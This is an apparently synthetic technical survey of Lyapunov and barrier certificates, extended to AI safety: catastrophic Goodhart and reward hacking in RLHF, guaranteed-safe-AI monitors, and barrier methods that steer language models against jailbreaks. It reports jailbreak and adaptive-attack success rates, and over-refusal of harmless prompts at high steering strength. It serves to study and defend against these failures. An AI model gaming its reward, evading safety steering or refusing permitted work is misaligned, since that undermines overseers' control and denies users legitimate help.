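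Verifying a continuous-time system requires bounds on the slope of V as well as on its values. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) extended the same verifier to compute the slope bounds, and chose training states using an estimate of where stability ends.

### When zero loss is the proof

No separate check is needed if the training loss already contains bounds that cover every state. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues train barrier functions this way in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026). In their sign convention, the barrier function B must be positive at every unsafe state, at most zero at every starting state, and falling wherever it equals zero. The program passes whole sets of states through the network and adds up the worst possible violations.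 If the sum is zero, all three conditions hold.

The experiments covered 13 systems with two to nine variables, with ten networks trained for each, and every run produced a valid certificate. On a linear system with eight variables, the average time was 1.0 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and checking, took 47.7 seconds and succeeded in eight of ten runs.

The number of variables was a poor guide to difficulty in these tests. The nine-variable system took 1.1 seconds, but a two-variable system with exponential terms took 19 seconds. Kranzlmüller and colleagues found that complicated dynamics need deeper networks, which are harder to bound. These times are not comparable with those for the quadrotor, because the third condition has to hold only on the surface where B is zero and none of the 13 systems included a neural controller.

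### Certificates for noisy systems

If the system is noisy, the verifier has to bound the average of V over all possible next states. In discrete time, some methods divide both the state space and the range of the noise into cells, which makes the amount of computation grow even faster. In continuous time, Itô's formula replaces the average with a term containing the second derivatives of V, so V has to be built from smooth units rather than ReLUs, whose slope jumps.

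*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) applies the zero-loss idea to reach-avoid certificates for such systems. The program bounds each violation of the certificate's conditions cell by cell, splits the worst cells, and merges neighbouring cells again to limit their number. It can train a controller at the same time. This worked for systems with up to five variables, whereas the examples for an earlier method for the same kind of system had only two.

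For ten variables, Kong and colleagues used random samples instead of cells. They kept most of the network fixed and adjusted only its last layer, which turned the search into a linear program that can handle a very large number of samples. With high confidence, the conditions hold everywhere except on a set of small probability under the sampling distribution. V may rise inside that set, and its location is unknown. The supermartingale argument requires the condition to hold at every state the system can visit, so this result does not bound the risk of leaving the safe region.

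In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) study noisy systems with unknown constants, such as a failure rate. They treat each constant as an extra state variable that never changes, so one certificate covers all its possible values. They use polynomials instead of neural networks and test the method on random walks.

### Using a value function as the potential

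Reinforcement learning already estimates a function that resembles a potential, the *value function* J(x), which is the total future cost when the system starts at x and follows the controller. It has the same form as the sum over the future path in the converse theorems, so each step lowers it by that step's cost. Berkenkamp and colleagues used this function as the potential for their pendulum.

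Most training methods multiply the cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is below 1, and the resulting value function may not decrease at every step. Take the unstable update x → 1.1·x with cost x² and γ = 0.8. The value function is the discounted sum of costs, J(x) = 31.25·x², which is finite but grows by 21 percent at every step. A value function is therefore only a candidate potential, and the verifier still has to check it.

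Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, choose the reward so that discounting does no harm. In the simplest case the system earns 1 per step once it is in a target set that it never leaves, and nothing before. From a state n steps away, the discounted reward is γ^n/(1 − γ). Subtracting this from its maximum gives

W = (1 − γ^n)/(1 − γ) = 1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1),

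which falls by γ^(n−1) with the next step. Abate and colleagues prove the corresponding result for random systems and for a wide class of requirements, including that the system visit some set again and again. The theorem assumes that the controller already meets the requirement with probability one and that the expected time to the rewarded states is bounded, so it identifies where to look for a certificate but does not replace the check.

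The experiments used small grid worlds in which a computer can solve for the value function exactly. A learned value function has errors that can easily hide the decrease. With γ = 0.9 and a target 100 steps away, W is almost 10 but falls by only 0.00003 in the next step. An approximation would have to be accurate to a few parts in a million to show this decrease.

### How large a system can be

Of the systems with these neural certificates, the largest with a proof for every state has nine variables and appears in the barrier tests of Kranzlmüller and colleagues. The largest with a neural controller has eight variables, and the largest with continuous noise has five. Linear systems are much easier, because solving one matrix equation yields a quadratic potential even for thousands of variables.

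For each token (word piece) in a conversation, LLaMA-3.1-8B stores 65,536 numbers that influence what it writes next, so after 1,000 tokens its state has about 65 million dimensions. Treating the text itself as the state makes the number of possible states finite, but checking a potential is no easier, because a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows roughly 10^5,108 texts of that length. If the system under study is training, the state includes all 8 billion weights.

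Bound propagation can work in high dimensions when the region to check is small. The same verifier has proved properties of large image classifiers, whose inputs have thousands of dimensions, but those proofs cover small changes to one given image, so the cell is tiny from the start and the bounds are tight. A Lyapunov condition has to hold across the whole level set, and splitting that large region into small cells takes too much computation in high dimensions.

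## Does the proof survive errors in the model or in the potential?

A certificate applies to a specified update rule f and potential V. The real system may not follow f exactly, and measurements of V may be wrong. A proof can tolerate both errors, but only if they have known bounds at every state the system might reach.

### A wrong model of the dynamics

Let f̂ be the model's update rule, and suppose the true next state is always within δ of the predicted one. Suppose also that V has Lipschitz constant L. Then

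V(f(x)) ≤ V(f̂(x)) + L·δ.

So V falls on the real system wherever the predicted decrease, V(x) − V(f̂(x)), exceeds L·δ. To prove only that the system stays in the level set at c, it is enough to show that V(f̂(x)) ≤ c − L·δ at every state in that set.

With the model 0.9·x and δ = 0.5 in the running example, the predicted decrease in V = x² is 0.19·x². The slope of V is at most 20 in the safe region, so L·δ is 10, and the predicted decrease exceeds this only when |x| is above about 7.25. With V = |x|, L is 1, so L·δ is 0.5, and the predicted decrease of 0.1·|x| exceeds this when |x| is above 5, which is the exact threshold. Both potentials prove that the system stays within |x| ≤ 10, but V = x² fails to show a decrease for |x| between 5 and about 7.25.

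A model error acts like a bounded disturbance. The same error recurs whenever the system returns to the same state, so it does not average out as mean-zero noise does. If the system is also noisy and the error shifts every possible next state by up to δ, the allowed average rise k grows by L·δ. With V = |x| and δ = 0.01, this adds 10 percentage points to the bound on the probability of leaving the safe region within 100 steps.

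Perrier (2025) argues in *Out of Control*, a position paper on control theory for AI alignment, that a guarantee about a language model's outputs has to cover both the randomness of the outputs and the error in the estimated parameters.

Measurements reveal the model's error only at states the system has visited. Suppose they show that the error is at most 0.1 for |x| ≤ 5, and we assume that it grows by at most 0.3 per unit of distance beyond that range. At x = 10 the error could then be 1.6, but the proof allows at most 1 there. The largest interval we can certify is |x| ≤ 7, where 0.9·7 + 0.1 + 0.3·2 = 7. If the error can grow by 0.6 per unit, the interval shrinks to |x| ≤ 5.8. More data from the middle of the region cannot confirm the assumed growth rate, because it concerns unmeasured states farther out.

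Model errors do more harm when the controller uses the model to plan. The controller picks the actions with the best predicted outcomes, and some actions look good only because the model is wrong about them.

### Keeping the system near its data

One remedy is to keep the system where the model has data. Let P(s, a) be the density of state s and action a in the training data, and let p be the lowest density we accept. Allowing only actions with P(s, a) ≥ p is not enough, because an allowed action can lead to a state where every action has density below p. Suppose p is 0.1. Action 1 has density 0.3 but leads to a state where every action has density 0.01. Action 2 has density 0.2 and leads to states where some action always has density 0.2. The rule allows both actions, but after action 1 the system has to take an action with density below p. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating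 distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) illustrates the problem with a drone that flies straight at a tree until it can no longer turn away.

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, avoid the trap with a function G that meets two conditions:

1. G(s, a) ≥ −log P(s, a) for every state and action.
2. After every state and action, some next action keeps G at or below its present value.

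The level set G ≤ −log p then contains only state-action pairs with density at least p, and a controller can stay in it forever. The least restrictive G is the negative log of the lowest density that the system will encounter if it acts as well as possible from then on. In the example, G is −log 0.01 for action 1 and −log 0.2 for action 2, so only action 2 is in the level set. G can be computed by starting from −log P and repeatedly replacing G(s, a) with the larger of −log P(s, a) and the smallest G available at the next state.

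G comes from the same data, so it has errors too. The method usually discounts the future by a factor γ, which lowers the guaranteed density from p to at most p^(1/γ^t) after t steps. With p = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, it is below 0.002 after 100 steps, even before other errors. Kang and colleagues show that γ can be 1 for some systems, such as stable ones, in which case the guarantee does not weaken over time.

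The experiments covered a simulated hopping robot, a lunar lander and the control of a patient's blood glucose. With a low density threshold, the controller exploited errors in the model and the hopper fell over. With a high threshold the hopper stood still, and with an intermediate one it hopped to its target. The learned G gave better results than a plain density limit on several of these tasks. But, as noted in the paper, high data density does not guarantee an accurate model, so a complete proof would still need a bound on δ inside the level set.

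### A wrong reading of the potential

Now suppose the model is right, but V can only be measured through a proxy W. If |W(x) − V(x)| ≤ ε at every state, the remedy is simple. Prove that W never rises past c − ε, and V never rises past c. With a proxy that is always within 5 of x², for example, we keep W at or below 95. Any start with |x| ≤ 9.4 is certain to qualify, so the error costs only a thin strip at the edge of the safe region. Readings that are too high merely make the system more cautious. If the model is wrong as well, the condition becomes

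W(f̂(x)) + L·δ ≤ c − ε,

where L now belongs to W. With noise, if W is a non-negative supermartingale that starts at W0, Ville's inequality limits the chance that V ever exceeds c to W0/(c − ε).

A small *average* error gives no such protection. Suppose W equals V except at one state in a million, where W is 0 and V is 1,000. The average error is only 0.001, and a system that visits states at random reaches one of these states about once in a million steps. But an optimiser that draws 10 million random states and picks the one with the lowest W will almost certainly pick one of them. In general, if the average error is η, the error at a state with probability q in the test data can be as large as η/q. Optimisation takes the system to states where q is tiny, so this bound is too large to be useful.

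Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) optimises language models in this way. Developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, then train the language model to get high reward. The reward works like an alignment potential with its sign reversed. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that a single bad output can cause trouble if the reward model scores it above the truly best output. Even a mediocre score for a bad output can slow training, because the language model may stall near that output on its way to better ones.

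To limit the damage, developers penalise departure from the original, or base, model. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q is the base model's distribution over outputs and P the trained model's. Training maximises the average reward minus β times this divergence. *GARDO* (2025), a method for image-generating models, starts from the known solution, in which the probability of each output is proportional to

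Q(x)·exp(U(x)/β),

with U the proxy reward. The errors in U therefore enter through an exponential. If β is 0.1 and the reward model overrates one of two equally good and equally likely outputs by 1, training makes that output about 22,000 times as likely as the other.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

According to Goodhart's law, a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL penalty can prevent this. The proxy reward is U = R + X, where R is the true reward and X is the error. (The paper writes V for the true reward, but here V is the potential.) The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−t·x) with t > 0, which includes more than power laws.

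Their central theorem assumes that the proxy reward U has a heavy upper tail and a finite mean under the base model. Then for any M, however large, and any ε > 0, however small, some distribution has an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the base model below ε.

The proof moves a little probability a long way. Pick a high threshold t, and raise the chance that U exceeds t to a/t, for some fixed a, without changing the relative odds of the outputs above t. These outputs score more than t, so they add at least about a to the average. The divergence is at most about

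(a/t)·log(1/Q(U > t)).

Because the tail is heavy, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t grows. The constant a can be as large as we like.

For instance, let U exceed t with probability t^(−3) for every t above 1. Three reweightings then give the following gains, compared with the most that any reweighting at the same divergence could gain if U were normal with the same variance:

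| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, before | Chance of exceeding t, after | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence | Largest gain if U were normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 1 in 100,000 | 15,000 | 0.0005 | 0.03 |

A second theorem shows that if the true reward R has light tails, its average must approach the base model's as the divergence tends to zero. The proxy can therefore rise without limit while the true reward ends up no higher than before training. This part of the argument does not require R and X to be independent.

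Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models by assuming that each step only appends a token to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Both assumptions hold for ordinary RLHF. Under them, a policy that chooses one token at a time can produce any reweighting of whole texts.

By the same theorem, if the harm done by the base model's outputs has a heavy tail, a tiny KL divergence does not limit the trained model's average harm. In the last row of the table, about 10,000 of every billion replies from the trained model would be of a kind that the base model would practically never write.

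### When the error has light tails

If the tails are light and R and X are independent, training shifts the distribution of R exactly as it would without the error, because the weight exp((R + X)/β) splits into exp(R/β) times exp(X/β). If R has no upper limit, its average grows without bound as β tends to zero. When R and X are independent normal variables with equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in R. Kwa and colleagues state the result for all light tails, but it needs tails thinner than every exponential. Otherwise the average of exp(U/β) is infinite for small β, and no best policy exists.

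The error must be independent of the true reward R. In an example from the paper, R is normal with variance 1, and the error X is normal with variance 4 when R is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is then unbiased at every value of R, and all the tails are light. But if we keep only outputs with a very high proxy reward, nearly all of them have |R| ≤ 1 and a large error. The paper says their average true reward tends to 0, but the correct limit is 1, because outputs with R near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high proxy reward. With either limit, selecting harder soon stops improving the true reward.

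The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to let both the reward and the divergence grow, which may leave room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. The model can then raise its score by making rare outputs more extreme, while keeping the divergence at that value by giving up quality elsewhere. A bounded reward rules out the catastrophe, but it can introduce a new error. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards would be penalized no more for a very large loss than for one at the clipping limit.

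To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's rewards looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, but on 30,000 random token sequences they could have had either kind of tail. The smaller model's rewards for random tokens looked roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that used the best one 1 percent of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward, at a divergence of 13.35.

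These results are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in the two models, but they don't rule it out. A sample of 16,000 is too small to reliably include an output that occurs once in a million, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards also don't show that the errors are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect the errors are not independent, because Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2023 that prolonged optimisation against small reward models lowers the true reward.

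### Later work on the theorem

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. They conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both have light tails, and give a heavy-tailed example in which optimisation goes too far. The light-tailed case still calls for caution, because in the example with R between −1 and 1 selection becomes useless although every tail is light.

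Another response is to replace the KL divergence. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses the *Rényi divergence* of order α > 1,

(1/(α − 1))·log Σ P(x)^α·Q(x)^(1−α),

which punishes large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more severely. For the second row of the table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 18, against a KL divergence of 0.0003. The paper proves that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in proxy reward if the tails are *sub-Weibull*, meaning that they fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some θ > 0. This excludes power laws, but for order 2 a finite variance is enough, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The bound stops the proxy from running away. It does not show that the true reward improves.

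The best policy under a penalty also doesn't determine how training goes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies training in k stages, resetting the reference to the current model at the start of each stage. In theory, this reaches the same end point as a single stage with β/k in place of β. In the experiments, the proxy rewards were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets. A certificate based only on the proxy and the final divergence would not capture this difference.

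### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend this style of proof from machines to advanced AI in general. A "guaranteed safe" system has three components:

1. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
2. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
3. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not.

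In a Lyapunov argument, the proposal's world model, specification and verifier correspond to the update rule, the safe region and the program that checks the certificate. The proposal allows world models that range in quality from a trained black-box simulator, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Where nobody can predict human behaviour, the model can list a set of possible behaviours, and the proof must hold for all of them. The specification must be something a system can satisfy completely, so that it gets no reward for pushing further. This removes part of the pressure that drives Goodhart's law.

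Critics reply that the remaining risk lies in the world model. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover. Engineers had proved that its software was free of certain faults, but nobody had proved that it would land on Mars. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Threats that involve living things are much harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes, while proving a new virus harmless might require simulating a body of 36 trillion cells for years. Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong.

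Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Like earlier bounds of this form, this one weakens as n grows. Finding ε is the harder problem, because a value measured under one policy may not hold for a policy that optimises against the model.

They also argue that if an AI is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because planning requires predicting the intended effects, whereas a safety proof requires bounding every relevant effect, including unintended ones.

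*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the proposal, argues that a model need not be exact. It can make a weaker prediction, for example that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, as long as the prediction is correct. The margin L·δ similarly allows for an inexact model in a Lyapunov proof. The paper proposes a *run-time monitor*, which compares observations with predictions and switches to a simpler backup controller when they don't match. It also suggests guarantees for short periods, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down.

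A monitor helps only if the system stays safe through the first unexpectedly large error. Suppose the running example normally stays within |x| ≤ 5, as it does when errors never exceed 0.5. The next predicted state is then at most 4.5 from zero, so the system can absorb one error of up to 5.5 before the backup takes over, provided the backup works everywhere in |x| ≤ 10. If a larger error is possible, or if the backup relies on the same faulty model, the alarm can come too late. The reply is therefore strong for machines with a known safe fallback, such as braking, but weak for harms that nobody can observe in time or undo, which include several of Dickson's examples.

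### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of the idea is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that AI could control physical systems, such as power grids, under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that provides such guarantees.

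The programme has since shifted its aim to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so fast that there was little point in training special ones to write proofs. In May 2026 his successor as director, Ammann, reported in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million had moved from that work to an open-source toolkit for writing and checking proofs. She also judged timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency has dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, though first-round projects were to run to completion.

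Dickson's objection is weaker for software. The program text and the rules of its language define the update rule almost completely, so δ can be close to zero. The hardware may still fail, though, and an attacker may find a route that the specification omits. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and plans tools to help people audit both.

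Lyapunov methods remain part of the programme. The thesis gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example of a certificate that is hard to find but easy to check. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists active work on supermartingale certificates at the University of Birmingham and on formal certification of AI agents at Oxford. It also lists an open call for cybersecurity projects. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

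## What have these methods guaranteed for language models?

We know the update rule of a text generator exactly, which is rarely true of a physical machine. The state is the text so far, and each step appends one token. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and a sampler draws one, so the draw is the only source of randomness. The safe region is harder to define, because no formula separates harmless text from harmful text. Researchers therefore train a classifier and use its score h as a barrier function, so that a text x counts as safe when h(x) ≥ 0. The resulting proofs are about the score, so they apply to the text's actual safety only as far as the classifier is right.

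*Taming AI Bots* (2023), an early treatment of language models as control systems, suggested barrier methods that change a text's meaning as little as possible. It also warned that a classifier with a blurred boundary cannot provide guarantees.

### Filtering the next token

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, put a barrier condition between the model and the sampler. Their fuller account, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), gives the procedure:

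1. The model computes the probability of each possible next token.
2. Starting with the most likely token, the classifier scores the text as it would read with that token added.
3. The filter removes the token unless the new score is at least γ·h(x), where γ is a fixed number from 0 to 1.
4. Once 30 tokens have passed, the filter rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and the sampler draws one.

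Suppose the present score is 0.5 and the model considers only four tokens. With γ = 0.8, the new score must be at least 0.4:

| Token | Probability | Score if added | Probability after filtering, γ = 0.8 | Probability after filtering, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 percent | 0.30 | 0 | 53 percent |
| B | 30 percent | 0.45 | 67 percent | 32 percent |
| C | 15 percent | 0.60 | 33 percent | 16 percent |
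| D | 5 percent | −0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Miyaoka and Inoue prove that, among all distributions that never produce a forbidden token, the one obtained by rescaling has the lowest KL divergence from the original. The divergence equals −log of the surviving probability, and that probability is 0.80 for γ = 0.8 and 0.05 for γ = 0. The result holds for a filter that checks the whole vocabulary, and a filter that stops at 30 tokens departs further from the original.

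If the first text has a non-negative score, every later text does too. This holds with certainty because the filter removes every draw that could break the condition. However, the guaranteed minimum score after k tokens is only γ^k·h(x(0)). With γ = 0.8, that is about 0.1 percent of the starting score after 30 tokens.

The argument also needs at least one token to pass at every step, and nobody has proved this for a real classifier. A text might reach a point where every continuation scores too low, and the published procedure has no rule for that case.

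The experiment used Llama 3 8B, an open model, and a small classifier that labels text as negative, neutral or positive. The score h was the positive label's share minus the larger of the other two shares. The 50 test prompts were the first five tokens of Reddit posts, chosen because they scored as positive but the unfiltered model's continuations did not. The model added up to 30 tokens to each prompt, and GPT-5-mini rated the results on a scale from 0 to 1.

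| Filter | Tokens removed per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| γ = 0 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| γ = 1 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

For γ below 1, the filter made generation about 20 percent slower and the text slightly less natural. At γ = 1, the filter does not let the score fall at all. This made generation almost five times slower, and one sample became a string of positive hashtags.

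When γ is 0, the filter simply refuses any token that would make the score negative. The results are so close to those for γ = 0.4 that the experiment offers little evidence that the extra barrier condition helps. The ratings also show that a score can be far from the property it stands for, since the filter keeps the classifier's score positive throughout, yet GPT-5-mini rated positiveness below 0.4 for every γ below 1.

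The problem arises partly because the classifier was trained on complete texts but is used here to score fragments. A sentence that begins "You are clumsy" may end as a compliment. Miyaoka and Inoue therefore also tested a version that draws three tokens at a time and scores only the end of each block. With two candidates per block, none of its texts were non-positive, compared with 30 percent for a method that picks the better of two candidates. With five candidates, neither method produced any non-positive texts. The guarantee for this version covers only every third token, because the score may fall below zero within a block.

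A later method, *RBCBF*, treats a violation as risk that has built up over many tokens. It goes back to an earlier point in the text and corrects the probabilities from there, because signals from the latest tokens often come too late for a good repair.

### Steering inside a single pass

To choose one token, a transformer turns every token of the text into a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. The last token's final vector determines the probabilities for the next token. Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, treat depth as time, so the layers become a continuous flow and the state is the whole set of vectors. They add one token in front of the prompt and let a controller steer its vector during the pass. The barrier function is

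h = c − (toxicity score of the last token's vector),

where c is the highest acceptable toxicity.

The controller cannot change h directly. Moving the first vector changes how fast the last one moves, much as an accelerator pedal changes a car's speed and not its position. Silvestre and colleagues therefore use a second function,

h₁ = dh/dt + α(h),

which the controller can influence directly. As long as h₁ ≥ 0, h meets the earlier barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −α(h) and cannot become negative. With α(h) = h, for example, a state with h = 0.2 may let h fall at a rate of 0.1, but not of 0.3. A pass that starts with the faster fall is outside the guarantee even though its toxicity is still acceptable.

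The theorem has two main conditions. The toxicity score must be smooth and not flat at or beyond the edge of the safe set, and the first vector must be able to change the last vector's velocity in every direction. Silvestre and colleagues prove that at any given state, almost every choice of attention weights meets the second condition. According to a survey, *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), the result is that a toxicity classifier gives a barrier function for almost every choice of weights.

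That claim is stronger than the proof allows, as Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*. The exceptional weights may differ from state to state. As a simple analogy, let x stand for the state and p for the weights. At any given x, x − p is zero for only one value of p, but every p has an x at which it is zero. A particular model may likewise lose control at some states, so someone has to check it at every state it might visit.

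The guarantee also covers only one pass, which produces one token. The next pass starts from a longer text with a new toxicity function, and the theorem assumes, without proving it, that this pass also starts in the safe set. Silvestre and colleagues leave the design of the controller to later work and report no experiments.

### Keeping a margin

Under the ordinary barrier condition, h may come arbitrarily close to zero, where a small error is enough to cross the threshold. Singh and colleagues keep h above a margin ε with a potential that becomes infinite there:

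V(h) = log(h/(h − ε)).

The required condition is dV/dt ≤ −β·(V(h) − V(h_c)), where h_c is a target level above ε and β sets the speed of recovery. Below the target, V must fall, so h must rise. With ε = 0.1, h_c = 0.3 and β = 2, h must rise by at least 0.115 per unit of time when it is at 0.2, whereas the ordinary condition would allow h to fall. By the theorem, h never drops below the smaller of its starting value and h_c.

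The proof keeps the continuous model of the transformer and adds several assumptions:

- The controller acts at every instant and with unlimited force.
- At the start, h is already changing at the required rate or better.
- The state stays in a region where the score is not flat and the controller keeps its influence. The filter does not hold the state in this region.

The model leaves out separate layers, rounding and the random choice of tokens, and Singh and colleagues claim nothing for deployed systems.

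The simulation has only two tokens, each a point on a circle, and one attention head. In 150 trials without disturbances, the median closest distance to the toxicity threshold was 0.340 with the new filter and 0.080 with the ordinary barrier filter. But the new filter used 56 times as much control effort, and two of its trials fell below the margin that the theorem guarantees. This probably happened because the simulated controller acts in discrete steps, although nobody has confirmed this by shortening them. When an adversary disturbed the control signal by up to 0.1, toxicity crossed the threshold in 18 percent of trials with the new filter and 55 percent with the old one. With disturbances of up to 0.2, the figures were 65 and 78 percent.

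### Steering from one token to the next

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) present BarrierSteer in *Barrier Steering*. It is the only one of these methods tested against attacks on real chat models. Its state is the *hidden state*, the vector that one layer, here the twentieth, computes for the latest token. The researchers ran harmful requests through each model, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe, and trained small networks b to tell the hidden states of safe replies from those of unsafe ones. Every token gets the label of its whole reply, so the harmless opening words of a harmful answer count as unsafe.

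During generation, the method compares the new hidden state z(t) with the previous one. If b(z(t)) is negative, it replaces the step between them with the nearest step u that satisfies

∇b·u + α·b(z(t)) ≥ 0,

where ∇b is the direction in which b rises fastest and α is the steering strength. The steered state is z(t−1) + u. For one barrier a short formula gives u, so no search is needed.

In an example where the hidden state is a single number, b(z) = 10 − z and α = 0.01. If the model moves the state from 9 to 12, then b is −2 and u can be at most −0.02, so the steered state is 8.98. If the model moves the state from 12 to 13, the steered state is 11.97, which is still outside the safe region.

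Tran and colleagues prove that the correction preserves safety, or reduces the violation exponentially, if the hidden state moves exactly as the controller commands. In a real model, the next hidden state depends on the next token and all the earlier text, so the theorem does not cover changes from one token to the next. The later layers can also turn a hidden state that scores as safe into harmful text. Tran and colleagues state in the paper's appendix that the method does not give a worst-case guarantee.

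The tests used HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful behaviours, of which 80 were kept out of training. The first pair of results averages nine standard attack methods, and the second is for an attack that adapts to the defence. All figures are percentages, without and with steering:

| Model | Standard attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | School maths problems solved |
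|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0 | 70 → 53 | 28 → 32 | 74 → 74 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20 → 21 | 64 → 63 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 42 → 43 | 21 → 21 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 28 → 29 | 25 → 13 |

Steering makes standard attacks succeed much less often on every model and adds little time. A benchmark run on Qwen2-1.5B took 39.4 seconds with steering and 35.3 without it, while SaP, an earlier method that solves an optimisation problem during generation, took 102. But the adaptive attack still succeeded against Gemma more than half the time, and steering halved Qwen's maths score.

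Steering strength (α) matters more than the main results suggest. The paper reports using α = 0.01 for all of them, but its appendix lists the same figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama under α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, adaptive attacks succeeded 73 percent of the time against Gemma, slightly more often than with no defence, and 61 percent of the time against Ministral. At α = 1, they succeeded only 3 percent of the time against Qwen, but the model refused 77 percent of harmless prompts.

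In another test, Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers on Qwen, one for each category of harm, and merged them into

B = −(1/κ)·log(e^(−κ·b₁) + … + e^(−κ·b₁₄)).

B never exceeds the smallest of the 14 scores, so if B ≥ 0, all of them are non-negative. The merged barrier cut harmful replies from 22.8 percent to 0.9 percent, while single barriers averaged 4.7 percent. The paper attributes this to covering all the categories.

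The choice of κ may be another explanation. B can be lower than the smallest score by as much as log(14)/κ, which is 264 for the κ = 0.01 used here. If all 14 scores were 5, B would be −259. Unless some scores reach the hundreds, no hidden state counts as safe, and every correction is a very strong push. With κ = 50, B is within about 0.05 of the smallest score, as intended, but the harmful rate was 7.6 percent, worse than for the average single barrier. The test also used α = 1, the setting that had made Qwen refuse most harmless prompts, and the results for merged barriers do not include refusals or maths scores.

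### Does a conversation settle down?

Over a whole conversation, one step is a turn. Dongre and colleagues, whose divergence D measures how far a model's word probabilities are from GPT-4.1's, describe its course by

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t).

Here g is the systematic change, η is noise that never exceeds ε in size, and δ is the effect of a reminder of the goal. If g pulls D back towards a level D*, they obtain the bound

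|D(t) − D*| ≤ λ^t·|D(0) − D*| + (ε − m)/(1 − λ),

where λ is between 0 and 1 and m is the average strength of the reminders.

Without reminders, this formula is the earlier worst-case bound for the running example, where λ was 0.9 and ε was 0.5. It cannot be right when reminders are added, because with the same λ and ε, an m of 0.6 makes the last term −1, and an absolute value would have to be negative after enough turns. A constant reminder lowers the resting level by δ/(1 − λ) and leaves the spread around it unchanged.

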